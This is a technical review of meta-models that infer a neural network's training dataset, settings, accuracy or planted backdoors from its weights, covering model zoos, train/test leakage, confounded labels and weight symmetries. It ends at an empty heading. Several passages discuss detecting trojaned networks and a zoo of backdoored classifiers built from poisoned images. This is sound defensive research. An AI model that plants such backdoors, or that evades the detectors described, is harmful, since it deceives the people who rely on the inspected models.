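# Reading a neural network's training data and hidden behaviours from its weights

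## What a meta-model is and what it tries to read

A meta-model is a machine-learning model whose input is another neural network, called the base network. Just as an image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat", a meta-model takes the trained base network's weights, the long list of numbers inside it, and returns a fact about that network. The fact might be which dataset the network's makers used, how accurate it is, or whether someone has hidden a malicious behaviour in it. A meta-model that returns a category, such as the name of a dataset, is called a meta-classifier.

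There are both practical and scientific reasons to read a network's weights. Anyone can download thousands of trained networks, but most come with little documentation of their training data, as Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reference Matters*. The weights are then the main evidence a user has. Training also produces the weights, so regularities in them may help explain how training works.

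Researchers call the wider area weight-space learning. Weight space is the set of all values that a network's weights could take. Terms within the area vary. Shin and colleagues write "metanetwork", and *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) uses "hypernetwork" as a synonym for "meta-model", but *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hypernetwork" for a network that generates another network's weights.

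### From data to weights to function

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, each layer takes the list of numbers $x_{i-1}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix $W_i$, adds a list of offsets $b_i$ called biases, and passes every result through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + b_i).$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The architecture determines the number of layers, their sizes and the choice of $\sigma$, and training sets the weights. "Weights" here means all the numbers that training adjusts, including biases and the parameters of normalisation layers. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in the same way.

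Training starts with random weights. The training program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The final weights depend on the dataset, on the training settings (such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights) and on a random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the batches. Changing only the seed gives a different list of weights, even when the two networks are about equally accurate.

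Once training stops, a network's weights and architecture together determine its output for every possible input, including inputs nobody will ever try. The network's function is this complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Its behaviour is the part of the function that an examiner observes on the inputs they try.

The two can differ even in a very small network. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for any finite set of test inputs between 0 and 1 there are two different ReLU networks, with three hidden neurons each, that agree on all of them. An example is easy to build. Take two neighbouring test inputs and choose $a < b$ strictly between them. The network

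$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$$

outputs zero everywhere except for a small tent between $a$ and $b$, where no test input falls. Shift the tent a little within the gap and the function changes, while the test results stay the same. The theorem does depend on ReLU. For smooth (strictly, analytic) choices of $\sigma$ such as tanh, Sarangi and colleagues show that almost any $2q+1$ inputs are enough to identify the function of a network with $q$ weights. That is reassuring in principle, but large networks have billions of weights, and no one tests them on a matching number of inputs chosen for the purpose.

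### The prediction problem

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, supplied the formal setting that most later work follows in some form. Let $S$ be the training dataset, $\lambda$ the training settings and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure. Then the weights are

$$W = \mathcal{A}(S, \lambda).$$

The seed sits inside $\mathcal{A}$, so unless someone fixes it, the same $S$ and $\lambda$ give a different $W$ on every run. Write $h(\cdot\,; W)$ for the function of the trained network and $P$ for the distribution from which the examples come. The network's true accuracy is the probability that it labels a fresh example correctly:

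$$\mathrm{Acc}_P(W) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X;W) = Y\}\big].$$

With $P$ held constant, every $W$ has exactly one true accuracy. A mapping from weights to accuracy therefore exists, though nobody can write it down, and the task is to approximate it from examples. Unterthiner and colleagues draw many settings $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, train a network with each, and measure the accuracy $T_k$ of each network on images held back from training. They then fit a predictor $\hat F$ that minimises the average squared error over the pairs:

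$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat F(W_k) - T_k\big)^2.$$

The same method applies to properties other than accuracy. Replacing $T_k$ with the name of the dataset or the presence of a backdoor, and the squared error with a loss suited to categories, gives a meta-classifier. The collection of networks, with their recorded settings and results, is called a model zoo.

Eilertsen and colleagues work in the opposite direction, predicting a network's training settings from its weights. They count the choice of dataset and architecture among these settings. They explain that this takes a learned predictor because the distance between two networks in weight space is a poor guide to whether their settings match. Two networks trained with the same settings can lie further apart than two trained with different ones. For instance, reordering a network's hidden neurons moves its weights to a distant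 point without changing the function it computes. The boundary between "trained on dataset A" and "trained on dataset B" therefore has to be learned from many examples.

Because they want to study training, Unterthiner and colleagues fit and evaluate their predictor only on weights that training produces, which make up a tiny part of weight space. The fit is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a network that someone has edited by hand or trained by a method absent from the zoo. The finished predictor takes only weights as input, but it still depends on the dataset indirectly, because every network in its own training set was trained on $S$.

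From here on, a property is "decodable" by a given class of meta-model if a meta-model of that class predicts it better than a stated baseline on networks the meta-model has not seen. A property that a linear classifier misses may still be decodable by a deep network.

### What there is to predict

Many studies try to recover facts about training, such as the dataset, the optimiser, the initialisation method, or whether the training images were augmented with altered copies. Some try to recover a statistic of the data. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) tries to infer the accents of the speakers whose recordings were used to train a speech recogniser, although the recogniser was not built to represent accents.

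Ateniese and colleagues use a network from a well-known textbook to illustrate how training can leave a readable mark. It has eight inputs, three hidden neurons and eight outputs, and its task is to copy whichever single input is switched on. After training, the hidden neurons' values approximate a different three-digit binary code for each input, such as 100 for one and 011 for another. Because only one input is on at a time, each code is one column of weights plus the biases, passed through $\sigma$, and a person could work it out from the weights by hand. This tiny network is a very easy case, and the paper's conclusion that one can read off the number of training examples is less impressive than it sounds, because the eight inputs were already visible in the architecture.

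Other studies predict ordinary performance, mainly accuracy on new examples but sometimes the gap between that and accuracy on the training data. Accuracy depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same accuracy, even if they were trained differently.

The remaining target is behaviour that normal tests miss. The standard example is the backdoor, also called a trojan. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe a trojaned model as one that performs well on normal data but misbehaves on inputs that contain a certain trigger pattern. The tent between two test inputs is a small, harmless example of this. Langosco, Alex and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained meta-models on clean and backdoored image classifiers to detect backdoors directly from the weights.

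These targets differ in where the labels come from. Whoever trains a network can log its dataset and optimiser, and a test run gives its accuracy, but there is no such record of hidden behaviour. As Atkinson observes, nobody would need a meta-model if the true answer were available for the networks they care about. Researchers therefore plant the behaviour themselves, train the meta-model on it, and hope that it also recognises behaviour planted by others. The use of meta-models in security depends on this, and high scores on the researchers' own backdoors do not show that it will happen.

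### Why use weights when test data could be used

Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that the case for predicting a network's accuracy from its weights alone is weak, since running the network on some held-out images would very likely give a strong estimate. They leave the images out because they hope to learn about training and generalisation from the structure of the weights, and predicting accuracy is only an indirect goal. They also note a minor advantage, which is that a prediction from weights can take less computation than a pass over a dataset.

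Facts about training are harder to get. A person who downloads a network often has no access to its training data, and running the network on their own images returns labels without revealing which optimiser was used. Ateniese and colleagues imagine a company that has full access to the model in a competitor's finished speech recogniser and wants to find out what made the secret training recordings so good.

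The argument is strongest for backdoors. An examiner who does not know the trigger can run any number of clean images through the network and see nothing wrong. The blog post *weights could be helpful for interpretation* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because most methods that analyse a network's internal activity need example inputs that set off the backdoor, which the examiner does not have. But if somebody added the backdoor by fine-tuning (further training of an existing network), the weights must have changed. Atkinson makes a similar point about "unknown unknowns", meaning behaviour triggered only by very rare combinations of input features.

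Every fine-tuning run changes the weights, even a harmless one, so experiments have to show whether the change made by a backdoor is recognisably different. Atkinson thinks weights should complement test data, because it would be foolish to throw away the information in a network's activity on real inputs.

### Two questions to keep apart

Much of the difficulty in interpreting this research comes from confusing the question of whether two networks do the same thing with the question of what can be decoded from a network's weights. The first depends only on the functions they compute, while the second depends on the particular weights and on the meta-model.

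If two networks compute exactly the same function but were trained with different optimisers, a meta-classifier might well name each optimiser correctly, because optimisers can leave their own patterns in the weights. A given meta-classifier might also miss a difference in function, returning "clean" for both a clean network and a copy with a backdoor.

Sarangi and colleagues limit their theory to properties that depend only on the function a network computes, which includes accuracy but excludes the choice of optimiser. A meta-classifier that identifies the optimiser has detected something real in the weights, but its success is not evidence that it has captured what the network does. Success at predicting accuracy is not conclusive evidence either, because the predictor may rely on a statistic that merely correlates with accuracy in the model zoo being studied.

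### How studies score a prediction

For numerical targets such as accuracy, the usual score is $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the predictor's mean squared error to that of the best constant guess. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that is no better than the constant scores zero or less. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, is the share of network pairs that the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. A predictor that gives every network too high a value but keeps them in the right order can do badly on $R^2$ and well on $\tau$, which is why Unterthiner and colleagues use $\tau$ when they apply a predictor to networks trained on an unfamiliar dataset.

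Studies of backdoor detectors commonly report AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. When the target has several categories, studies report accuracy instead. Accuracy means little without the rate for guessing, which is 20% if the choice is among five equally common datasets.

### A short history

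The idea began in computer security, with models simpler than today's neural networks. Ateniese and colleagues (posted in 2013, published in a journal in 2015) used a decision tree as a meta-classifier to infer properties of the training data from hidden Markov models for speech and support vector machines for internet traffic. Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) extended the attack to neural networks in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*. The two founding studies of the present field appeared in 2020. Eilertsen and colleagues predicted training settings and Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy, each from thousands of small image classifiers they had trained for the purpose and then released. Later researchers designed meta-models that respect the symmetries of weights, and Langosco and colleagues applied meta-models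 to backdoors in 2023. In March 2026 Han and colleagues published what they call the first unified taxonomy of weight-space learning, though narrower surveys had already covered symmetry and searching collections of models. The newest work uses general-purpose language models instead of purpose-built meta-models. *WeightBench* (2026) evaluates them as "weight-space programmers", and earlier work in this line had them identify the tasks of trained networks from the parameters.

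## How collections of trained networks are built and split

The makers of a model zoo, a collection of trained networks, decide which training settings vary, which runs to keep and which networks to hold back for testing. Those decisions limit what can be concluded from a good score on the zoo.

### Making a zoo step by step

The builders of a collection first choose what will differ between its networks. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) defines a zoo by its dataset, architecture and training settings, and varies only the settings within each zoo. Eilertsen and colleagues vary all three. Their Neural Weight Space dataset consists of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that slide small filters across the picture. For each run in the main collection, a program draws one of five image datasets, a learning rate, a batch size, an optimiser, an activation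 function (the $\sigma$ of each layer), an initialisation method, augmentation on or off, and five features of the architecture. Even without the learning rate, which is continuous, there are 466,560 possible combinations, so the main collection's 13,000 runs can cover fewer than 3% of them. Each option still appears in thousands of runs. Another 3,000 runs keep the architecture fixed.

Schürholt and colleagues use a grid instead. Their grid for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 256 combinations of initialisation, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). They train each combination with ten random seeds, which gives 2,560 networks. A grid makes it easy to find two networks that differ in only one setting, but this one has just two learning rates.

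Unterthiner and colleagues train every network in their Small CNN Zoo for 86 epochs, or passes through the training images, whether or not it has converged, because a regularity found only in converged networks might not hold earlier in training. Eilertsen and colleagues stop each run when it no longer improves, since the number of steps needed depends on most of the settings. Both groups also convert their datasets to a single input format, because otherwise the shape of the first layer could reveal which dataset a network was trained on. Unterthiner and colleagues convert colour images to greyscale, and Eilertsen and colleagues resize all images to 32 by 32 pixels and use three colour channels.

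During training, a program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Eilertsen and colleagues save 20 per run, so 16,000 networks yield 320,000 snapshots. Schürholt and colleagues save one before training and one after each epoch, usually 51 in all. The number of snapshots is easy to mistake for the number of separately trained networks. The survey by Han and colleagues lists 320,000 for the Neural Weight Space dataset and 30,000 for each of the Small CNN Zoo's four datasets, but the Small CNN Zoo has over seven times as many separately trained networks.

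Every saved network then needs labels, usually its logged settings and measured accuracy. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, add the error on artificially corrupted images. For their ResNet-18 networks (a widely used CNN with about 11 million weights), they also apply a fixed formula to the weights to get a rough bound on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. This label is useful for checking a meta-model because the mapping from weights to label is known exactly.

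Some training runs fail. Unterthiner and colleagues discard networks with numerical breakdowns such as infinite gradients, which removes only 19 of 120,000. Schürholt and colleagues delete checkpoints that contain undefined or extremely large values. More often, a network trains without numerical problems but learns nothing. In the Small CNN Zoo, the distribution of test accuracy on the three balanced datasets peaks at about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, and these networks remain in the collection. Eilertsen and colleagues also found that their networks fell into learners and non-learners. They dropped the non-learners when modelling accuracy as a function of the settings, which reduced the number of networks from 13,000 to about 10,500.

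Keeping networks that failed to learn can make accuracy look easy to predict. For example, if half the networks in a zoo score exactly 10% and the other half average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a predictor that can only tell the two halves apart gets an $R^2$ of 0.97 but cannot rank the working networks.

The last step is to split the collection of networks. Unterthiner and colleagues train and tune their predictors on 15,000 networks per dataset and use the rest only once, to test the best predictor. Schürholt and colleagues use 70% of runs for training, 15% for validation (tuning the meta-model) and 15% for testing, and keep all checkpoints from a run in the same set.

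### From small CNNs to transformers and public hubs

The early zoos are large because their networks are tiny. The best networks in the Small CNN Zoo have 4,970 weights each and reach 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Unterthiner and colleagues note that the smallest CNNs they know of that pass 90% have around a million weights. Three of the 27 zoos that Schürholt and colleagues released use ResNet-18, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 averages 92%.

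Developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained network, called a backbone, instead of training every network from scratch. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) follow this practice in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. Vision transformers (ViTs) process images with the architecture behind most language models. The researchers pretrained ten of them on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Seven learned from the labels, and three learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned each backbone in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, for a total of 250 networks including the backbones.

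Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say that only a small fraction of those networks has been released, so they built a larger ViT zoo on the same plan, with 728 networks from five backbones. They also added a zoo of 1,600 ResNet-18 networks, a zoo of ViTs in many sizes, and a set of ResNet-18 networks with planted backdoors.

In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) used models from Hugging Face, a public repository of trained models, instead of a purpose-built zoo. They searched for four kinds of computer-vision model and found 22,055. A program then checked whether each model would load and whether its weights could be cut into pieces of the required form, until 2,000 models for training and 200 for validation had passed. Together they hold 171 billion weights. For about 31% of the collection, the architecture can't be inferred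 from the model's name, and half the collection has no information about training data.

Those gaps matter less for the system the team trained, an autoencoder, because it learns to compress and rebuild weights and so needs no labels. The paper concludes that curated zoos are "not indispensable". That is reasonable for learning a compressed representation, but a meta-classifier that identifies a network's training dataset needs example networks whose training datasets are known.

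| Collection | Networks | Weights per network | Data | What varies | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Weight Space, Eilertsen and colleagues | 16,000 (320,000 snapshots) | about 20,000 to 390,000 | 5 image datasets | dataset and settings at random; architecture too in 13,000 runs | 12,000 training, 4,000 test |
| Small CNN Zoo, Unterthiner and colleagues | about 120,000 | 4,970 | 4 image datasets | settings at random, one seed each | 15,000 per dataset for training, the rest for testing |
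| 27 zoos, Schürholt and colleagues | 50,360 | about 2,500 to 11.3 million | 8 image datasets, one per zoo | seed only, or a grid with ten seeds per point | 70/15/15 by run |
| ViT zoo, Falk and colleagues | 250 | about 22 million | ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | backbone and fine-tuning settings | none fixed |
| ResNet-18 zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 1,600 (16,000 checkpoints) | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | learning rate, weight decay, seed | 1,120/240/240 by run |
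| ViT zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 728 (3,640 checkpoints) | 21.7 million | CIFAR-100 fine-tuning | 5 backbones, fine-tuning settings | 70/15/15 by run |
| Varying ViT zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 1,015 (5,075 checkpoints) | 2 to 86 million | CIFAR-100 fine-tuning | architecture, 8 backbones, fine-tuning settings | by run, plus 15 architectures kept for testing |
| Backdoored zoo, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 600 | 11.2 million | poisoned CIFAR-10 | type of attack, share of poisoned images, target class | same side as the matching clean network |
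| Hugging Face collection, Falk and colleagues | 2,200 | up to 1.3 billion | half undocumented | uncontrolled | 2,000 training, 200 validation |

### When only the seed varies

For some of their zoos Schürholt and colleagues fix one combination of settings and repeat it with 1,000 seeds. This suits the question of how much the starting point matters. It is a poor test of whether a meta-model can tell good networks from bad, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues object that with the ResNet-18 zoos of this kind, prediction becomes a matter of seed noise. (They make the same complaint in passing about the ViT zoo of Falk, Meynent and colleagues, where it is wrong, since that zoo varies the optimiser, the learning rate and the final layer.)

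The measured accuracies support the objection. The finished ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 average 92.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. Two networks give different answers on an average of 6.6% of the 10,000 test images, so chance in which images are in the test set would alone give the gap between two equally good networks a standard deviation of about 0.26 points. There may therefore be almost no difference in true accuracy for a meta-model to find.

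Even so, Schürholt and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.97 for predicting accuracy on this zoo with a linear model. This is probably because the benchmark includes checkpoints from different stages of training, as it must, since another of its tasks is to predict each network's epoch. Accuracy rises steeply from the first stage to the last, so a predictor that can estimate how long a network has trained can also estimate its accuracy closely.

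### Near-copies on both sides of the split

A test on unseen networks is informative only if those networks are not near-copies of networks in the training set. Checkpoints from the same run are obvious near-copies, so recent model zoos keep all checkpoints from a run in the same split. Networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds are a less obvious case.

Unterthiner and colleagues looked for this problem in a collection that Jiang and colleagues published in 2019, which had three seeds per combination of settings and no rule to keep the three together. The quantity to be predicted was the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and on new data. Its variance was about $10^{-5}$ between networks that differed only in seed and about $10^{-3}$ across all the networks.

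Suppose a meta-model recognises which training network has the same settings as the test network and simply copies its answer. The difference between two independent values with variance $10^{-5}$ has an expected square of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so the score is

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{2\times 10^{-5}}{10^{-3}} = 0.98.$$

The meta-model would look almost perfect without having learned anything about generalisation. Unterthiner and colleagues call this a possible shortcut but do not show that any published predictor relied on it. Jiang and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which can memorise less than a deep network. Unterthiner and colleagues removed the risk in their own zoo by using one seed per combination.

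Schürholt and colleagues knew of this argument but still used ten seeds for each combination of settings, to separate the effect of the seed from that of the settings. Their splitting rule keeps all checkpoints from one run in the same split, but the ten runs with identical settings can end up in different splits.

They also built each grid zoo twice, once with fresh random seeds and once with the seeds 1 to 10 at every grid point. With fixed seeds, two networks that have the same seed and initialisation method start from identical weights. In the MNIST zoo, ten seeds and four methods make 40 starting points for 2,560 networks, so nearly every starting point has networks in both the training and test sets. A linear classifier trained on the raw weights identified the initialisation method with 94.3% accuracy with fixed seeds and 42.6% with random ones, where guessing gives 25%. The same drop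 appears in all eight pairs of CNN zoos. With fixed seeds, the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the 40 starting points, which would not help it classify networks from other sources. A classifier trained on layer-wise statistics (a few summary numbers per layer) scored 79.8% with fixed seeds and 77.6% with random ones.

The problem is worse with fine-tuned networks. In the zoo of Falk and colleagues, two pretrained backbones lie about 2,750 units apart in weight space on average, while a fine-tuned network lies about 325 units from its own backbone, or only about 3 if the optimiser is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For many purposes, the 250 networks are therefore ten networks with small variations. A meta-classifier trained on this zoo to distinguish label-based from label-free pretraining has only three label-free backbones to learn from, however many fine-tuned copies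 of them the zoo contains.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues split their ViT zoo by run, so descendants of all five backbones appear in both the training and test sets. Success on this split means that a meta-model can handle new fine-tunings of familiar backbones. Their varying ViT zoo is stricter because it reserves six architectures of familiar size and the nine largest for testing, but those networks still descend from the same eight backbones as the training set. Holding out a whole backbone would be a harder test. The Hugging Face collection may also have related models in both sets, since its admission checks cover whether a model loads and can be processed, but not whether it shares an ancestor with another model.

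### One label read through another

A clean split does not help when two labels go together throughout the zoo. Take 400 networks, half trained on dataset A and half on dataset B, whose makers mostly used the Adam optimiser for A and SGD for B:

| | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 180 | 20 |
| Dataset B | 20 | 180 |

A meta-classifier that detects only the optimiser, and labels Adam networks "A" and SGD networks "B", classifies 360 of the 400 networks correctly, or 90%. Its accuracy is about the same on a random held-out quarter, because the four cells keep roughly the same proportions, with about 45, 5, 5 and 45 networks. On a new zoo with 100 networks in every cell, the same classifier scores 50%, which is chance. The problem is visible in the original zoo's two small cells, where the classifier gets all 40 networks wrong.

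Pooling existing zoos can accidentally confound the dataset with the training settings. In the seed-only zoos of Schürholt and colleagues, the small MNIST networks use the tanh activation function and one initialisation method, while the CIFAR-10 networks use a different activation function, initialisation method and learning rate. Each zoo is sound by itself, but a meta-classifier trained on both to identify the dataset could succeed by detecting these settings, without finding any trace of the images.

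Eilertsen and colleagues draw every setting independently, so dataset and optimiser are uncorrelated at the start of training. Discarding networks that fail to learn can introduce a correlation. If a collection starts with 100 networks for each combination of dataset and optimiser, and 80 of those trained with SGD on dataset B fail, then 100 of the 120 remaining SGD networks were trained on dataset A, and the optimiser can be used to help predict the dataset. People who build these collections should therefore check the counts both before and after filtering.

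Kalogeropoulos and colleagues designed their collections to avoid two such links. Public ViTs of different sizes come from different pretraining recipes, so a meta-model could confuse size with recipe. To prevent this, they cut every smaller network out of a large pretrained one, keeping the first few blocks and, within each block, the parts with the largest weights. In the backdoor zoo, every backdoored network has a clean "twin" with the same architecture, settings and seed, and the two differ only in the backdoored network's poisoned training images. Both twins go on the same side of the split.

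The twins remove an easy clue, but they do not make the planted backdoors typical of real ones. Each attack poisons between 5% and 50% of the training images, which means at least 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. An attacker who poisoned fewer would produce a network unlike any in the zoo.

### What a zoo costs

*Hyper-Representations* (2024) reports the computing time needed for the zoos of Schürholt and colleagues. A single zoo took between three hours and three days on machines with up to 64 processors, and the whole set took around 30,000 processor hours. This averages a little over half an hour on one processor per network, which is low because most of the networks are very small.

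Collections of larger networks contain fewer of them, from 120,000 tiny CNNs to a few hundred ViTs, because larger networks cost more to store and train. The finished networks in the Small CNN Zoo have about 600 million weights in total, fewer than a single language model with a billion weights. At four bytes per weight, they take up 2.4 gigabytes. The 16,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues need about 700 gigabytes, and 120,000 language models of seven billion weights each would need 3.4 million gigabytes.

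The meta-model's input must also fit in memory. For ViTs with about 21 million weights, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could fit only one layer of a standard graph-based meta-model on a graphics processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. They excluded ViTs with more than about 48 million weights from their comparison across model sizes because the standard method needed too much computing power.

Han and colleagues observe that attempts to build collections of larger networks usually work with only part of the weights or with undertrained networks. An alternative is to collect LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that fine-tune a large model while its original weights stay fixed. Their survey lists a zoo of 60,000 adapters for an image generator, each fitted to a single picture from a set of celebrity faces, and another of 161,000 adapters based on ImageNet categories. An adapter works only on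 the model it was made for, so researchers cannot use a zoo built on one reference model to test whether a meta-model would work on adapters for another.

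## Turning weights into input for a meta-model

The designer of a meta-model must choose how to present each network's weights to it. The meta-model's encoder turns those weights into features a predictor can use. Unlike the pixels of an image, which come in a fixed grid, weights have no natural order, because many different lists of weights compute exactly the same function.

### One function, many lists of weights

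Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Listing the two incoming weights and then the two outgoing ones gives (2, −1, 3, 4). The network outputs 6 for an input of 1 and 8 for an input of −2.

Swapping the two neurons gives the list (−1, 2, 4, 3) and leaves the function unchanged, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The first neuron can also be rescaled without changing the function. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x) = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ for every $x$, $1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$ can replace $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which gives the list (6, −1, 1, 4). Both new lists are $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ units from the original in weight space. The list (2, −1, 3, 5) is only 1 unit away, but it computes a different function, with an output of 10 instead of 8 at $x = -2$.

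A change to the weights that leaves the function the same is called a weight symmetry. For a hidden layer with weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, followed by a layer with weights $W_2$, reordering the neurons means

$$W_1 \mapsto P W_1, \qquad b_1 \mapsto P b_1, \qquad W_2 \mapsto W_2 P^{\top},$$

where $P$ is a matrix that shuffles rows. Rescaling has a similar form, with a diagonal matrix $D$ of positive numbers:

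$$W_1 \mapsto D W_1, \qquad b_1 \mapsto D b_1, \qquad W_2 \mapsto W_2 D^{-1}.$$

A layer of 16 neurons has $16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$ possible orders. Each network in the Small CNN Zoo has three 16-channel layers, so it has about $9 \times 10^{39}$ reordered copies. Rescaling adds infinitely many more, because the scale of each ReLU neuron can take any positive value.

Neurons can be reordered with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, but whether they can be rescaled depends on the function. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) explains that tanh allows only a change of sign, and that GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, allows no rescaling. Transformers have another symmetry in their attention heads, the units that compare different parts of the input. A head multiplies its input by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix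 $W_K$, but only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ affects the comparison. Either matrix can therefore be transformed by any invertible matrix, as long as the other is transformed to cancel the change. The same is true of the two thin matrices in a LoRA adapter.

The order of neurons in a layer carries no information about training, because they normally all start with random weights from the same distribution, which makes every order equally likely. Their scale can carry some information, for example when the network is trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ for the neuron $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $6^2 + 1^2 = 37$ for its equivalent $1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$, so training favours the first version. An encoder that ignores scale may therefore lose evidence about the training settings, even though it loses nothing about the function.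 Kozyra and Bronstein do not rescale the weights on input, so the encoder can still use their magnitudes.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write $\theta$ for a network's weights and $g\theta$ for the same weights after a symmetry $g$, such as a reordering. An encoder $r$ is invariant if its output stays the same:

$$r(g\theta) = r(\theta).$$

An encoder $F$ that returns features for each neuron or weight is equivariant if its output is reordered in the same way as its input:

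$$F(g\theta) = g F(\theta).$$

In the example network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives (6, −4). Swapping the neurons changes this to (−4, 6), so the list of products is equivariant under reordering. The products add up to 2 in either order, so their sum is invariant. A prediction about a whole network, such as its accuracy, should also be invariant to reordering.

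Many encoders use several equivariant layers followed by one invariant step, such as an average. The combination is invariant because $r(F(g\theta)) = r(gF(\theta)) = r(F(\theta))$. Putting the invariant step last lets the earlier layers compare individual weights before it removes the detail. Han and colleagues describe the goal using a quotient space, where all weight lists related by symmetries are a single point.

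### Flattened weights

The most direct approach is to write all the weights as one long list. Eilertsen and colleagues fed flattened weights to a one-dimensional CNN, which slides short filters along the list and computes weighted sums of a few neighbouring numbers at each position. Later layers combine these sums into a prediction. If the architecture is known, the list contains enough information to rebuild the network.

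The weakness of using a CNN to read weights is that it looks for patterns among neighbouring numbers. Adjacent pixels in a photograph usually show the same object, but adjacent numbers in a list of weights often belong to neurons that are next to each other only because of the numbering. Filters are an exception when the network being read is itself a CNN. The nine numbers in a 3-by-3 filter have a meaningful arrangement, and reordering the channels moves them as a block. A one-dimensional CNN can use that arrangement if the list keeps the nine numbers together, but it still treats each new order of the blocks as a new input.

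A designer can augment the training set with randomly reordered copies of each network, but these can cover only a tiny share of the $9 \times 10^{39}$ possible orderings. Full invariance would be very restrictive for a linear meta-model. To give the same answer for incoming weights $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(w_2, w_1)$, whatever their values, it must multiply both weights by the same coefficient, so it can use only their sum.

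Networks of different sizes also produce lists of different lengths, and a meta-model whose last layers expect a fixed length cannot process them unless they are padded or cut to that length.

### Layer-wise statistics

An encoder can compute summary statistics for each layer instead of reading individual weights. For example, it can take the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of a layer's weights, and the same seven statistics for its biases. This replaces 4,970 weights and biases with 56 numbers for a four-layer network from the Small CNN Zoo. A small neural network or a set of decision trees can then make predictions from these numbers with very little computation.

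Reordering doesn't change these statistics, because the mean and percentiles of a set of numbers don't depend on their order. The statistics do change under rescaling. In the example, rescaling the first neuron raises the mean incoming weight from 0.5 to 2.5.

Layer-wise statistics lose the information about which weights belong together. The lists (2, −1, 3, 4) and (2, −1, 4, 3) contain the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, so all their layer-wise statistics match. But only the outgoing weights are swapped in the second list, so the second network computes $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and outputs 8 for an input of 1, where the first network outputs 6. A predictor that uses only layer-wise statistics cannot distinguish these networks, however many training examples it has.

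### Sorted weights

Sorting removes the arbitrary order but keeps more detail. One version sorts whole neurons, for instance by the size of their incoming weights, and moves each neuron's outgoing weights with it. Both (2, −1, 3, 4) and (−1, 2, 4, 3) then become (−1, 2, 4, 3), which keeps all the information about the function.

Sorting becomes unreliable when two neurons nearly tie. If their incoming weights are 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change can reverse their order, and all the numbers attached to them move to new positions. Rescaling a neuron can also change its place in the order. Even without ties, the first neuron in one sorted network may not have the same function as the first neuron in another.

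The other version, which some backdoor detectors use, separately sorts the numbers in each weight tensor (the array that holds one layer's weights). The result is invariant to reordering and amounts to a complete set of percentiles. It also shares the main flaw of layer-wise statistics, which is that it loses the pairing of incoming and outgoing weights. For example, the lists (2, −1, 3, 4) and (2, −1, 4, 3) both become (−1, 2) and (3, 4).

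### Equivariant layers

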